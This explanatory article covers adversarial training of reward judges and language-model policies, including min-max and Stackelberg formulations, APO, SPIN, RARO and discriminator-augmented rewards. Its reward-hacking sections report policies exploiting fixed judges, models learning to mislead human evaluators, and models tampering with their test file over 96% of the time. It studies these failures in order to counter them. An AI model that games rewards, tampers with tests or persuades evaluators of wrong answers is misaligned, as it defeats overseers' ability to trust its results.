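# Training a judge and a policy against each other: min-max and Stackelberg formulations

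## What are the judge, the policy and the game between them?

Developers often train a language model, called the policy, with the help of a second model, called the judge. The policy writes answers to prompts, the judge scores them, and training adjusts the policy to raise its scores. When the judge has learned its scoring from people's choices, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the simplest version, the judge stays fixed while the policy trains, and a policy that trains long enough tends to find bad answers that score well. A family of proposals therefore keeps training the judge too, and treats the two models as players in a game. Some of these are min-max games, in which the judge's objective is the exact opposite of the policy's. Others are Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a choice and the other reacts to it.

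### The policy, the judge and what each optimises

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. The product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$,

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

"Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for this distribution $\pi$. A policy can put half its probability on one answer and half on another, which matters once there is an opponent.

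"Judge" here means any learned model that scores the policy's answers, including reward models, discriminators (which tell two sources of text apart), critics and verifiers. A reward model gives each answer a number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. People are poor at assigning such numbers directly, so developers usually ask them to compare answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had people pick the best of four continuations, fitted a reward model to their choices, and trained the language model against it.

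With two answers per prompt, the standard way to turn choices into numbers is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It takes the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ to be $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A gap of zero means a coin flip, and a gap of 2 means the higher-scoring answer wins about 88% of the time. Fitting the judge means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss over the recorded choices:

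$$\mathcal L_{BT}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it. The loss also includes no term for answers that appear in no comparison, so the judge's network extrapolates their scores.

The policy then trains to maximise the judge's score minus a penalty for straying from a reference policy $\pi_{ref}$, usually the model as it was before this stage:

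$$J(\pi,\theta)=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{ref})$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference would rarely give. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving. For a fixed judge this objective has an exact solution:

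$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Under this formula, if the judge overrates an answer by one unit, the optimal policy multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

### Why a fixed judge fails

Raising the judge's score without raising true quality is called reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in a set-up that many later papers copied. Human labels cost too much to measure true quality throughout training, so they used a large reward model in place of humans. They treated its "gold" scores as the truth and used them as labels to train smaller proxy judges. When they optimised against the proxies, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

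Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed $d(a-b\log d)$. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest, it followed $d(a-bd)$ and so peaked at $d=a/(2b)$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted their results up to $n=60{,}000$.

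Random scoring errors alone would not cause the fall in true quality. If the proxy's score were the true score plus well-behaved independent noise, some high-scoring answers would be overrated by chance. Selecting high scorers would then raise true quality less than the scores, but would still raise it. The Bradley–Terry loss suggests a source of more harmful errors, since it is computed on comparisons between the starting policy's answers. As the policy changes, it produces answers unlike any in the judge's training data, and among those it shifts toward the ones the judge overrates.

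More recent experiments by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) fit this account. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they tracked a fixed judge's accuracy on the policy's current answers. On a summarisation task with a standard training method, accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed, while the proxy reward kept rising.

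The harm that hacking does to the final policy varies a good deal. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the same method raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 35.6% to 89.9%, despite any hacking. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, it lowered the win rate of a policy that size from 47.9% to 42.3%. Another model supplied the "truth" in these experiments too.

*It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's choices with those of human annotators. The judge was the best of ten and did well on standard preference pairs. When it compared answers that two different policies wrote to 1,000 prompts, it disagreed with the annotators on roughly 40% of the pairs (the abstract gives 35%). Some of the disagreement may arise because two machine-written answers are harder to tell apart than a good answer and a deliberately poor one, but machine-written answers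 are what the judge has to score in training.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't make the judge any better on the outputs the policy ends up producing. In Gao and colleagues' runs it acted like early stopping, in that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. They warn that this result could be sensitive to their settings. The penalty is still worth having, because Ono and colleagues find that a very small one ($\beta=0.001$) lets the reward collapse even under their own, more robust method.

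More comparisons would make the judge better, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study an idealised model in which answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $s$. They prove that a policy with KL budget $K$ and a judge built from $M$ comparisons can gain at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

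where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even if every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data side of this ceiling by only about 37%. Their experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, match the square-root-of-log curve closely ($R^2=0.992$ for the smallest judge). A plain logarithm does nearly as well (0.990), so what the data really establish is that returns diminish steeply. The experiments used best-of-$n$ and reweighting of sampled answers, and trained no policy.

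That theorem assumes that someone chose the pairs in advance, without knowing their rewards. The obvious way to avoid this assumption is to collect comparisons on the policy's current answers and refit the judge. The 2019 paper already included periodic retraining of this kind as an option. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes a system called WebRL that trains its reward model on the policy's own trajectories for the same reason. The survey still lists robustness under sustained optimisation as an open problem.

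### When nobody can check the judge

Retraining assumes that someone can label the new answers correctly. This is roughly true for summaries of forum posts, but much less true when the judge is a language model that predicts what people would approve of after reflection.

Language models already serve as judges. In the basic method, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model receives instructions for judging, a question and two answers, and names the better answer. Such judges are open to reward hacking too. In *Echo-N1* (2025), a policy rewarded for sounding human to a strong language model got ever higher rewards for ever stranger text. Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained models to predict what a person would say next in a conversation, and a language model scored how close each prediction came. The scores rose throughout training, but people asked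 to choose the more human-like of a real reply and a generated one picked the generated one less often than before.

Bhatia and Goodman could catch the failure because they had the real replies. There is no such record for checking a judge of reflective approval. Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* gives a precise version of what such a judge should predict. Let $J$ be a system that answers questions, and let $R_J$ be the answer that a person reaches after days of work on a question, free to consult $J$ along the way. $J$ reflects that person's considered judgment if $J=R_J$, that is, if further reflection doesn't change the answer. Testing this takes days per question. And because the person can consult $J$ throughout, a sufficiently persuasive mistake might survive the test.

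The same difficulty arises in coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should aim at what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. *Position* (2026) points out that, unlike accuracy or competence, the result of this extrapolation cannot currently be checked against anything external.

People's immediate approval is a poor substitute for their careful judgment. According to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. When the experimenters rewarded correctness instead, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. A developer can pay people to deliberate at length over a small set of answers and use their verdicts to constrain the judge. Those verdicts can't cover every answer that a training run produces,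 so the judge extrapolates to the rest, and the policy's training searches for high scores there.

### The vocabulary of games

Once the judge trains as well, each model's optimal choice depends on the other model. In game theory, a player's best response is its optimal choice given what the other player does. The exponential formula above is the policy's best response to a frozen judge.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, the game is zero-sum when the judge is chosen, from all judges consistent with the human comparisons, to give the policy's answers the lowest possible score. In a general-sum game, the two objectives need not be opposed. A judge trained to predict human choices does no worse when the policy scores well, as long as people also like the answers.

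A saddle point is a pair of choices in a zero-sum game from which neither player gains by moving alone. If the policy maximises a payoff $U(\pi,\theta)$ and the judge minimises it, the pair $(\pi^*,\theta^*)$ is a saddle point when

$$U(\pi,\theta^*)\;\le\;U(\pi^*,\theta^*)\;\le\;U(\pi^*,\theta)\qquad\text{for all }\pi,\theta.$$

A saddle point is a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. Suppose two judges fit the human data equally well, but one scores long answers 1 and short answers 0, while the other does the reverse. A policy that writes long answers half the time has an expected score of ½ under either judge, and a judge that averages the two gives every answer ½. Neither can do better by changing alone, so that pair is a saddle point. If the policy had to pick one length and the judge could not average, there would be no saddle point, and the policy would score 0 if it committed first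 and 1 if it moved second.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when a leader commits first, foreseeing the follower's best response. The judge leads, for instance, if its designer sets its parameters in the knowledge that a policy will then train against it to the limit. Written out, this is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem whose constraint is that another variable solves its own optimisation problem:

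$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta,\pi_\theta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \pi_\theta\in\arg\max_\pi J(\pi,\theta).$$

Here $L$ might be the judge's error on the answers that $\pi_\theta$ writes after training on the judge's scores. Ordinary reward modelling instead measures error on answers that already exist.

### Four choices

Proposals for training a judge and a policy together differ in four main respects. The first is what the designer rewards the judge for, which may be agreeing with human comparisons or giving the policy low scores. In adversarial preference optimization, the designer rewards the judge for distinguishing the policy's answers from expert ones.

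The game also needs anchor data, the human or expert data that limit which judges the training may choose. Without them, a judge trained only to score the policy low could lower every score without limit, and the Bradley–Terry loss would not penalise this because it ignores a constant shift. The anchor can be a set of expert answers that must keep their scores, or a bound on how far the judge may move from one already fitted to human choices. Ono and colleagues analyse such a bound, a small ball around the weights of the reward model's last layer. A tighter anchor brings the game closer to training against a fixed judge.

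The next choice is whether the policy or the judge moves first. A policy that moves first has to do well against whatever judge follows, while a judge that moves first has to hold up against a policy optimised to exploit it. In the toy game with averaging, both orders lead to the same score, but this is usually not guaranteed in general-sum games.

Finally, the setup needs a schedule for updating the judge and the policy, because equilibrium definitions use best responses but training takes gradient steps. The judge may stay frozen for thousands of policy steps and then retrain from scratch. The two may take turns, switching after every step or every few steps (alternating gradient updates), or one may learn much faster than the other (two-timescale updates), so that it stays close to its best response as the slower one changes.

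## What if the judge learns to tell the policy's answers from expert answers?

Refitting a judge on the policy's current answers usually takes new human labels. A developer with a stock of expert answers can do without them by assuming that an expert's answer to a prompt is always better than the policy's. Every new answer from the policy then comes with a label, so the judge can keep training for as long as the policy does. In this setup, which comes from image generation, the judge learns to separate expert answers from the policy's, while the policy learns to write answers that score as well as the experts'.

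### From generated images to imitation

A generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, trains two neural networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that a sample came from real data and not from the generator. In the original game, one network minimises and the other maximises the same quantity:

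$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{data}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb E_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

If $p_{data}$ is the distribution of real samples and $p_g$ the distribution of generated ones, the best discriminator for a fixed generator is $D^*=p_{data}/(p_{data}+p_g)$. Against that discriminator, the generator in effect minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are equal. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the game converges to its equilibrium if both players can update their functions directly. The result doesn't cover real networks, because their functions change only through their parameters.

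Practitioners soon gave the generator a different loss. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated samples with near certainty, so $D$ is close to 0. The slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to the discriminator's raw score is $-D$, so the generator gets almost no gradient. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) notes that maximising $\log D$ works better in practice. The slope of $\log D$ is $1-D$, which is close to 1 for the same samples. With this change, the two networks no longer have exactly opposite objectives.

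Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), applied the idea to learning from demonstrations. Here the learner has records of what an expert did and no reward at all. An older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, first finds a cost function under which the expert does better than any other policy, and then trains a policy on that cost. Ho and Ermon proved that the cost and the policy found this way form a saddle point, and that the limit placed on the cost function determines what the policy learns. Write $\psi(c)$ for a penalty on the cost function $c$, and $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ for how often the policy and the expert take each action in each situation. The resulting policy minimises

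$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)-H(\pi),$$

where $H$ is the policy's entropy (its randomness) and $\psi^*$ is a function derived from $\psi$, its convex conjugate. So the limit on the judge sets the yardstick for closeness to the expert. If the judge must be a weighted sum of some fixed features, with a bound on the size of the weights, the yardstick is the distance between the policy's average features and the expert's. The policy can then differ from the expert in any way that those features don't register.

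### The objective of adversarial preference optimization

Researchers had already tried GANs and GAIL on text when Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (APO), set up the game for a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Their objective is

$$\min_{r}\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim gold}[r(x,y)]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_r)<\eta_2,\qquad D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})<\eta_1.$$

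"Gold" is the distribution of expert answers. The policy raises its average score, and the judge widens the expert answers' lead over the policy's answers. $P$ is the actual probability that people prefer one answer to another, and $Q_r$ is the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the judge's scores. The $\eta_2$ constraint therefore keeps the judge close to human preferences, and the $\eta_1$ constraint is the usual limit on how far the policy moves.

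The limit on the judge is essential. For a single prompt, the payoff is $U=\sum_y(\pi(y)-gold(y))\,r(y)$. Suppose the judge may be any function, and choose $r(y)=-k\,(\pi(y)-gold(y))$ for some positive $k$. This judge marks down whatever the policy writes too often, and the payoff becomes

$$U=-k\sum_y\big(\pi(y)-gold(y)\big)^2.$$

If the policy differs from the experts at all, the sum is positive, and letting $k$ grow sends the payoff to minus infinity. If the policy matches them exactly, the payoff is zero for every judge. Hence

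$$\min_r U(\pi,r)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \pi=gold,\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With an unlimited judge, the objective therefore requires the policy to match the expert exactly. Ho and Ermon prove the corresponding result for GAIL, where, with no penalty on the cost function, the costs act as Lagrange multipliers that force the policy's behaviour to equal the expert's. They add that exact matching is useless in practice, because a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most of the good things an expert might do. APO has one gold answer per prompt, so an exact match would mean giving that answer every time. If the limit on the policy rules out an exact match, every permitted policy has a worst case of minus infinity, so the objective can't rank them.

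Keeping the judge close to human preferences helps, though less than the formula suggests. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a judge that predicts this exactly must score the two about 0.85 apart. But a typical dataset records only one choice per pair. Cheng and colleagues estimate the constraint with the Bradley–Terry loss on these choices, which keeps falling as the judge scores the chosen answer further above the rejected one. A judge flexible enough to score the chosen answer higher in every pair could therefore still multiply all its scores without limit. Inconsistent human choices and short training runs make this unlikely in practice.

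### The game that APO actually trains

For the judge's step, Cheng and colleagues freeze the policy, have it answer the prompts that come with gold answers, and pair each of its answers with the gold one. They then replace the linear gap in the objective with the Bradley–Terry loss, for the sake of stable training. The judge minimises

$$-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{gold})-r(x,y_\pi)\big)\big]+\beta_2\,\mathcal L_{BT}(\text{human comparisons}),$$

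where $\beta_2$ weights the human data. In effect, the pairs of gold and policy answers become additional comparisons in which the gold answer always wins. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, chose the same loss for a related method. They point out that under a linear loss, continued training drives the scores of generated answers to minus infinity.

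The replacement also turns the game from zero-sum to general-sum. Let $\Delta$ be the judge's score for the gold answer minus its score for the policy's answer. In the written objective, the judge gains exactly what the policy loses when $\Delta$ grows. In the trained version, the judge's loss on a pair is $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, while the policy still gains one unit for each unit $\Delta$ falls. Suppose $\Delta$ is 4 on one prompt and −2 on another, so its average is 1 and the judge's average loss is 1.07. If $\Delta$ becomes 0.5 on both prompts, its average falls to 0.5 and the judge's average loss falls to 0.47. Both players are better off, which can't happen in a zero-sum game.

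The game isn't zero-sum because the Bradley–Terry loss is curved, flattening as the gap between the judge's scores for the expert's and the policy's answers widens. The judge's gradient on a pair has weight 0.5 at a gap of 0 and under 0.01 at a gap of 5. This keeps the judge from continually widening gaps that are already large, but it also means that results about the min-max objective no longer carry over automatically. The term for human comparisons doesn't cause this problem, since it doesn't depend on the policy and adding it to the policy's payoff wouldn't change the policy's best response. *A game-theoretic approach for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) mentions a similar equivalence between a zero-sum GAN and one whose generator has its own cost function.

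The policy's step is ordinary training against a fixed judge, so any standard method works. Cheng and colleagues used three that train on batches of answers written and scored beforehand. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on the best of four answers. RRHF raises the probability of higher-ranked answers relative to lower-ranked ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of better and worse answers, using a loss computed only from the policy's own probabilities. They did not test APO with online reinforcement learning, which they found too slow for their resources.

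### What APO achieved

Cheng and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter policies and a dataset in which annotators had compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They set aside 20,000 of its prompts for the judge and 66,000 for the policy. They used GPT-4 to produce the "gold" answers because human experts would have cost too much. About 5,000 requests broke OpenAI's content rules, and the researchers used stock refusals as the answers to most of those.

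The table shows how often each judge agrees with human choices on held-out pairs, and its calibration error, which is the average gap between the probabilities it predicts for those choices and how often people make them.

| Judge | Test accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base judge, human comparisons only | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| Base judge trained further on human comparisons | 63.5% | 0.041 |
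| APO, round 1 | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| APO, round 2 | 67.1% | 0.025 |
| APO, round 3 | 67.6% | 0.031 |
| APO with the linear loss, round 1 | 63.9% | 0.067 |
| APO without the judge's KL term, round 1 | 56.6% | 0.167 |
| APO, judge updated sequentially, round 1 | 64.2% | 0.057 |
| APO, judge updated sequentially, round 2 | 63.6% | 0.087 |
| APO, judge updated sequentially, round 3 | 64.2% | 0.093 |

Most of the improvement came before the policy had changed. The first APO judge, trained on pairs of GPT-4's answers and the starting policy's, gained 3.7 of the eventual 4.5 points. The next two rounds together added less than a point. With about 4,700 test pairs, each figure has a sampling error of roughly 0.7 points, so those later gains could be noise. Further training on human comparisons alone barely helped, which suggests that the GPT-4 answers added useful information. These results are weaker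 evidence that the judge needs to track a changing policy.

Without its KL term, the judge is trained only to tell GPT-4's answers from the policy's. That judge predicted human preferences with 56.6% accuracy, not far above guessing, and Cheng and colleagues found it too poor to train a policy. The differences between GPT-4's answers and Alpaca's evidently don't help much in predicting which of two ordinary answers people prefer. In this experiment, most of the judge's accuracy came from the human comparisons, and the adversarial pairs added to it.

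Updating the judge sequentially, so that each round's judge continues from the previous one, worked worse than retraining it from the base language model. The calibration error rose to 0.093, three times that of the retrained judge. In the second round the sequential judge still produced the policy with the highest average score, but in the third it failed to align the policy. It must have misranked the policy's answers, because these multi-round runs used rejection sampling, which depends only on how the judge ranks the four answers. Poor calibration therefore can't be the direct cause. The judge's accuracy on the fixed set of human test pairs didn't reveal the problem. It scored 64.2%, slightly above the base judge, which had trained policies without trouble.

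The policies trained with APO's judges did somewhat better than those trained with the base judge. Cheng and colleagues measured how often each policy's answers beat the starting model's. The win rate rose from 68.9% to 74.2% with DPO, from 62.8% to 69.6% with RRHF, and from 35.8% to 36.4% with rejection sampling, where there were many ties. GPT-4 compared the answers on the full test set, but it had also written the answers that APO's judge learned to prefer, so some of the gain may reflect a bias toward its own style. Human annotators also favoured the APO versions on 100 prompts.

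A developer with 20,000 GPT-4 answers could instead fine-tune the policy on them directly. Cheng and colleagues tried this and concluded that the answers are more useful for training the judge, but their results only partly support that. Alpaca fine-tuned directly on the answers scored 2.18 on their evaluation reward model. Using the same answers to train the judge in APO gave 2.61 when the policy was trained with DPO, but 1.99 with RRHF and 1.61 with rejection sampling.

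### A judge hidden inside the policy

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the method of Chen and colleagues, uses no separate judge. In each round, the current policy $p_t$ first writes answers to the prompts in a fine-tuning dataset. In principle, a judge $f$ then learns to score the dataset's answers above the policy's, and the next policy maximises its average score under $f$ minus $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from $p_t$. The best next policy is proportional to $p_t\exp(f/\lambda)$, by the exponential formula for a fixed judge.

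That formula also works in reverse. Any policy $p$ is the best response to the judge $f=\lambda\log(p/p_t)$, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. One can therefore put this expression into the judge's loss and minimise over $p$ directly:

$$\mathbb E\left[\log\Big(1+\exp\Big(-\lambda\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log\frac{p(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\Big)\Big)\right],$$

where $y$ is the dataset's answer and $y'$ is the old policy's. The constant cancels because the loss compares two answers to the same prompt. A new policy that doubles the probability of $y$ and halves that of $y'$ amounts to a judge that scores them $\lambda\log 4$ apart. Fitting the judge and finding the policy's best response to it become one calculation, which is nearly the DPO loss with the dataset's answer always in the winning place.

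SPIN uses no human comparisons to constrain the judge. Chen and colleagues prove that it reaches its global optimum only when the policy's distribution equals the data's, which is also the optimum with an unlimited judge. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers has the same optimum, so any advantage must come from how the methods behave with limited data and training. Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned on the data. Further ordinary fine-tuning brought no gain or made the model worse. SPIN, with a 50,000-example subset, raised its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of standard benchmarks, from 58.14 to 63.16, and its score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations, from 5.94 to 6.78. These results were comparable to those of DPO with 62,000 additional preference pairs.

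### A critic that reasons before it decides

The judges so far produce a number immediately, which is a handicap when telling a good answer from a bad one requires reasoning, as in mathematics. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) had the judge, which they call a critic, write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), trains a model to reason using only questions and expert answers.

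Their derivation helps to explain why these games look alike. Suppose one wants the policy to make the expert answers as probable as possible. A model that reasons first could reach the same answer through an enormous number of reasoning texts, and summing over all of them is impractical. So Cai and colleagues look for the reward function $r_\phi$ whose optimal policy, again given by the exponential formula, makes the expert answers most probable. The gradient for the reward's parameters is

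$$\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb E_{expert}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]-\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]\Big).$$

Maximum likelihood raises the scores of expert answers and lowers the scores of the policy's answers, as APO's linear objective does. The linear gap is therefore the correct signal for maximum likelihood if the policy is at its best response $\pi^*$, but training uses the current policy in place of $\pi^*$. Cai and colleagues used the critic's probability of labelling an answer "expert" as the reward. This probability stays between 0 and 1, so the scores can't grow without limit.

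Training was unstable when the critic judged one answer at a time. As the policy approaches the expert's level, the critic can only guess, which makes the rewards noisy. RARO therefore shows the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, and lets it declare a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it picks the expert's answer, and the policy gets 1 if the critic picks the policy's. On the mathematics tasks, a tie gave the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.6, so the critic does better by declaring a tie when its chance of being right is below 55%. The two rewards add up to 1.15 after a tie and 1 otherwise, so this game is also general-sum.

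One language model plays both roles. Both train with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of outputs per prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Cai and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that uses four given numbers to make 24. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 54.4%, against 40.7% for fine-tuning on the expert solutions and 57.7% for reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers.
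- DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. RARO reached 57.5% with a 7-billion-parameter model. The best alternative without a checker reached 49.3%, and training with a checker reached 66.2%.
- In the poetry task, GPT-5 compared each poem with a published one on the same theme. The 7-billion-parameter model won 25.0% of the comparisons, and the best alternative won 5.9%.

One of the alternatives closely resembles SPIN. It uses three rounds of DPO, each training the policy to favor the expert's answer over one that the policy had just written. On Countdown, accuracy was 40.4% after one round and 32.2% after three. On DeepMath with the largest model, it fell from 36.9% to 32.8%, well below the model's 44.2% before any training. SPIN's gains on general benchmarks evidently don't extend to problems where the policy has to discover reasoning that the expert answers leave out.

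The critic is also useful after training. When Cai and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and had the critic judge a knockout tournament among them, the largest model's accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. For poems, a tournament left that model's win rate at 25.0%. One likely reason for the difference is that poems have nothing like an answer key. In mathematics, the expert's answer comes close to being one during training, because the critic should declare a tie when both answers are the same.

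Using DeepMath and the smallest model, Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time to see which ones kept training stable. The full method reached 41.3%, with a standard error of about 2 points.

| Component removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replay of past answers | 35.4% |
| The critic's written reasoning | 35.9% |
| Comparison in pairs | 36.9% |
| The option of a tie | 38.6% |
| Sharing one model between both roles | 39.4% |

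With replay, half of the critic's training pairs come from a store of all the policy's earlier answers. Without it, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. The policy appeared to be cycling through old tricks that the critic could no longer detect, and eventually the critic labeled every pair a tie. It also constantly labeled pairs as ties when it had to answer without reasoning. The differences for ties and for the shared model are small enough to be due to chance.

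Even the full method was unstable on poetry, where the rewards of the policy and the critic oscillated throughout training, though the poems' scores tended upwards. RARO takes only 15% to 32% longer per step than training with a checker, but it needs more steps because the critic first has to learn to tell the policy's answers from expert answers.

### Adding a discriminator to a checker

Where a program can check answers, a discriminator can supply what the program misses. Code that passes its tests may still be unreadable, or may pass because the model tampered with the tests. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two signals. An answer $y$ to prompt $x$ earns

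$$R=\mathbb 1[y\text{ passes the check}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x),$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's probability that a human wrote the answer. The function $\phi$ selects what the discriminator gets to see, such as the code without the reasoning that led to it.

The average reward is the pass rate times the discriminator's average score on passing answers. For an ideal discriminator, that average score is

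$$\frac12-\frac14\sum_z\frac{(\rho(z)-\pi(z))^2}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)},$$

where $\rho$ and $\pi$ are the distributions of what the discriminator sees from the demonstrations and from the policy's passing answers. The score peaks at ½ when the two agree. Damani and colleagues considered other rewards based on $D$, such as $\log(D/(1-D))$. The average of that one is never positive, so a policy could lose by passing the check more often. The plain probability is always positive and never exceeds 1, which keeps the gradients steadier.

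In a bug-fixing task, this method and reinforcement learning on the check alone both raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50% to about 65%. The model trained on the check alone tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to, whereas the model trained with the discriminator made edits about as small as human ones. In story writing, where a language model's preference served as the check, this method raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. The model trained on the check alone won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.

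To test reward hacking directly, one version of Countdown let the model edit the file that tested its solution. Models rewarded only for passing that test tampered with the file more than 96% of the time. A KL penalty made no real difference at any strength tried, up to $\beta=0.01$. Damani and colleagues suggest that a tampered file shares most of its text with an honest one, so tampering adds little to the KL divergence. With the discriminator, tampering fell to 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

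The demonstrations for that task came from another language model, and 10% of them contained tampering. An ideal discriminator that sees only whether an answer contains tampering would strongly push a policy that tampers 96% of the time to stop. It would give a tampered answer a score of $0.1/(0.1+0.96)$, or 0.09, and an honest one 0.96. At a tampering rate of 1%, however, the scores would be 0.91 and 0.48, which would push the rate back up towards the demonstrations' 10%. Matching the demonstrations therefore doesn't explain a rate as low as 1%. Perhaps the policy by then produced tampered files too rarely for training to reinforce them. Damani and colleagues claim only that demonstrations of good behaviour can create pressure against hacking.

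Both the discriminator and the check were necessary. When the model was trained on the discriminator's score alone, it made small, human-looking edits and fixed no more bugs than before. RARO, by contrast, used its critic to successfully train a policy on mathematics without a checker. The tasks differ, but so do the judges. RARO's critic reasons in text and is given an expert answer alongside the policy's, while this discriminator takes one answer and outputs a probability. RARO's accuracy dropped by more than 5 points without the critic's reasoning, which suggests that the difference between the judges matters.

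Damani and colleagues used several measures to keep training stable. The discriminator trained alone for the first 20 steps. After that, it learned only from policy answers that passed the check, half of them recent and half drawn from the whole run. It also stopped updating whenever its accuracy on the latest answers reached 80%, to keep it from getting too far ahead of the policy. For stories, they had another model summarise plot, style and tone, and showed the discriminator only the summaries. A discriminator that read the full stories relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. The researchers say these measures reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

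## What if the judge is the most pessimistic one the data allow?

A discriminator lowers the policy's score wherever the policy's answers differ from the experts'. With human comparisons, a developer can instead lower the score only where the data leave it uncertain. Many judges fit a finite set of comparisons almost equally well, and they disagree most about answers that the comparisons barely cover. In max-min training, the policy maximises its score under whichever of these judges rates it lowest, so it gains little from an answer that only some of them rate highly.

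### Paying the judge to be pessimistic

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, put this into one objective:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\eta\Big(\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi,\,y_0\sim\pi_{base}}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})\big]\Big)+\mathcal L_{BT}(r).$$

The judge minimises a weighted sum of the policy's lead in score over a baseline policy $\pi_{base}$ and the judge's loss on the human comparisons. It can fit the comparisons less well if that lowers the policy's lead by enough. The weight $\eta$ sets how much the lead counts relative to the loss, and as $\eta$ approaches zero the judge becomes an ordinary fitted reward model. Because the lead is measured against the baseline, the judge can't reduce it by lowering every score equally.

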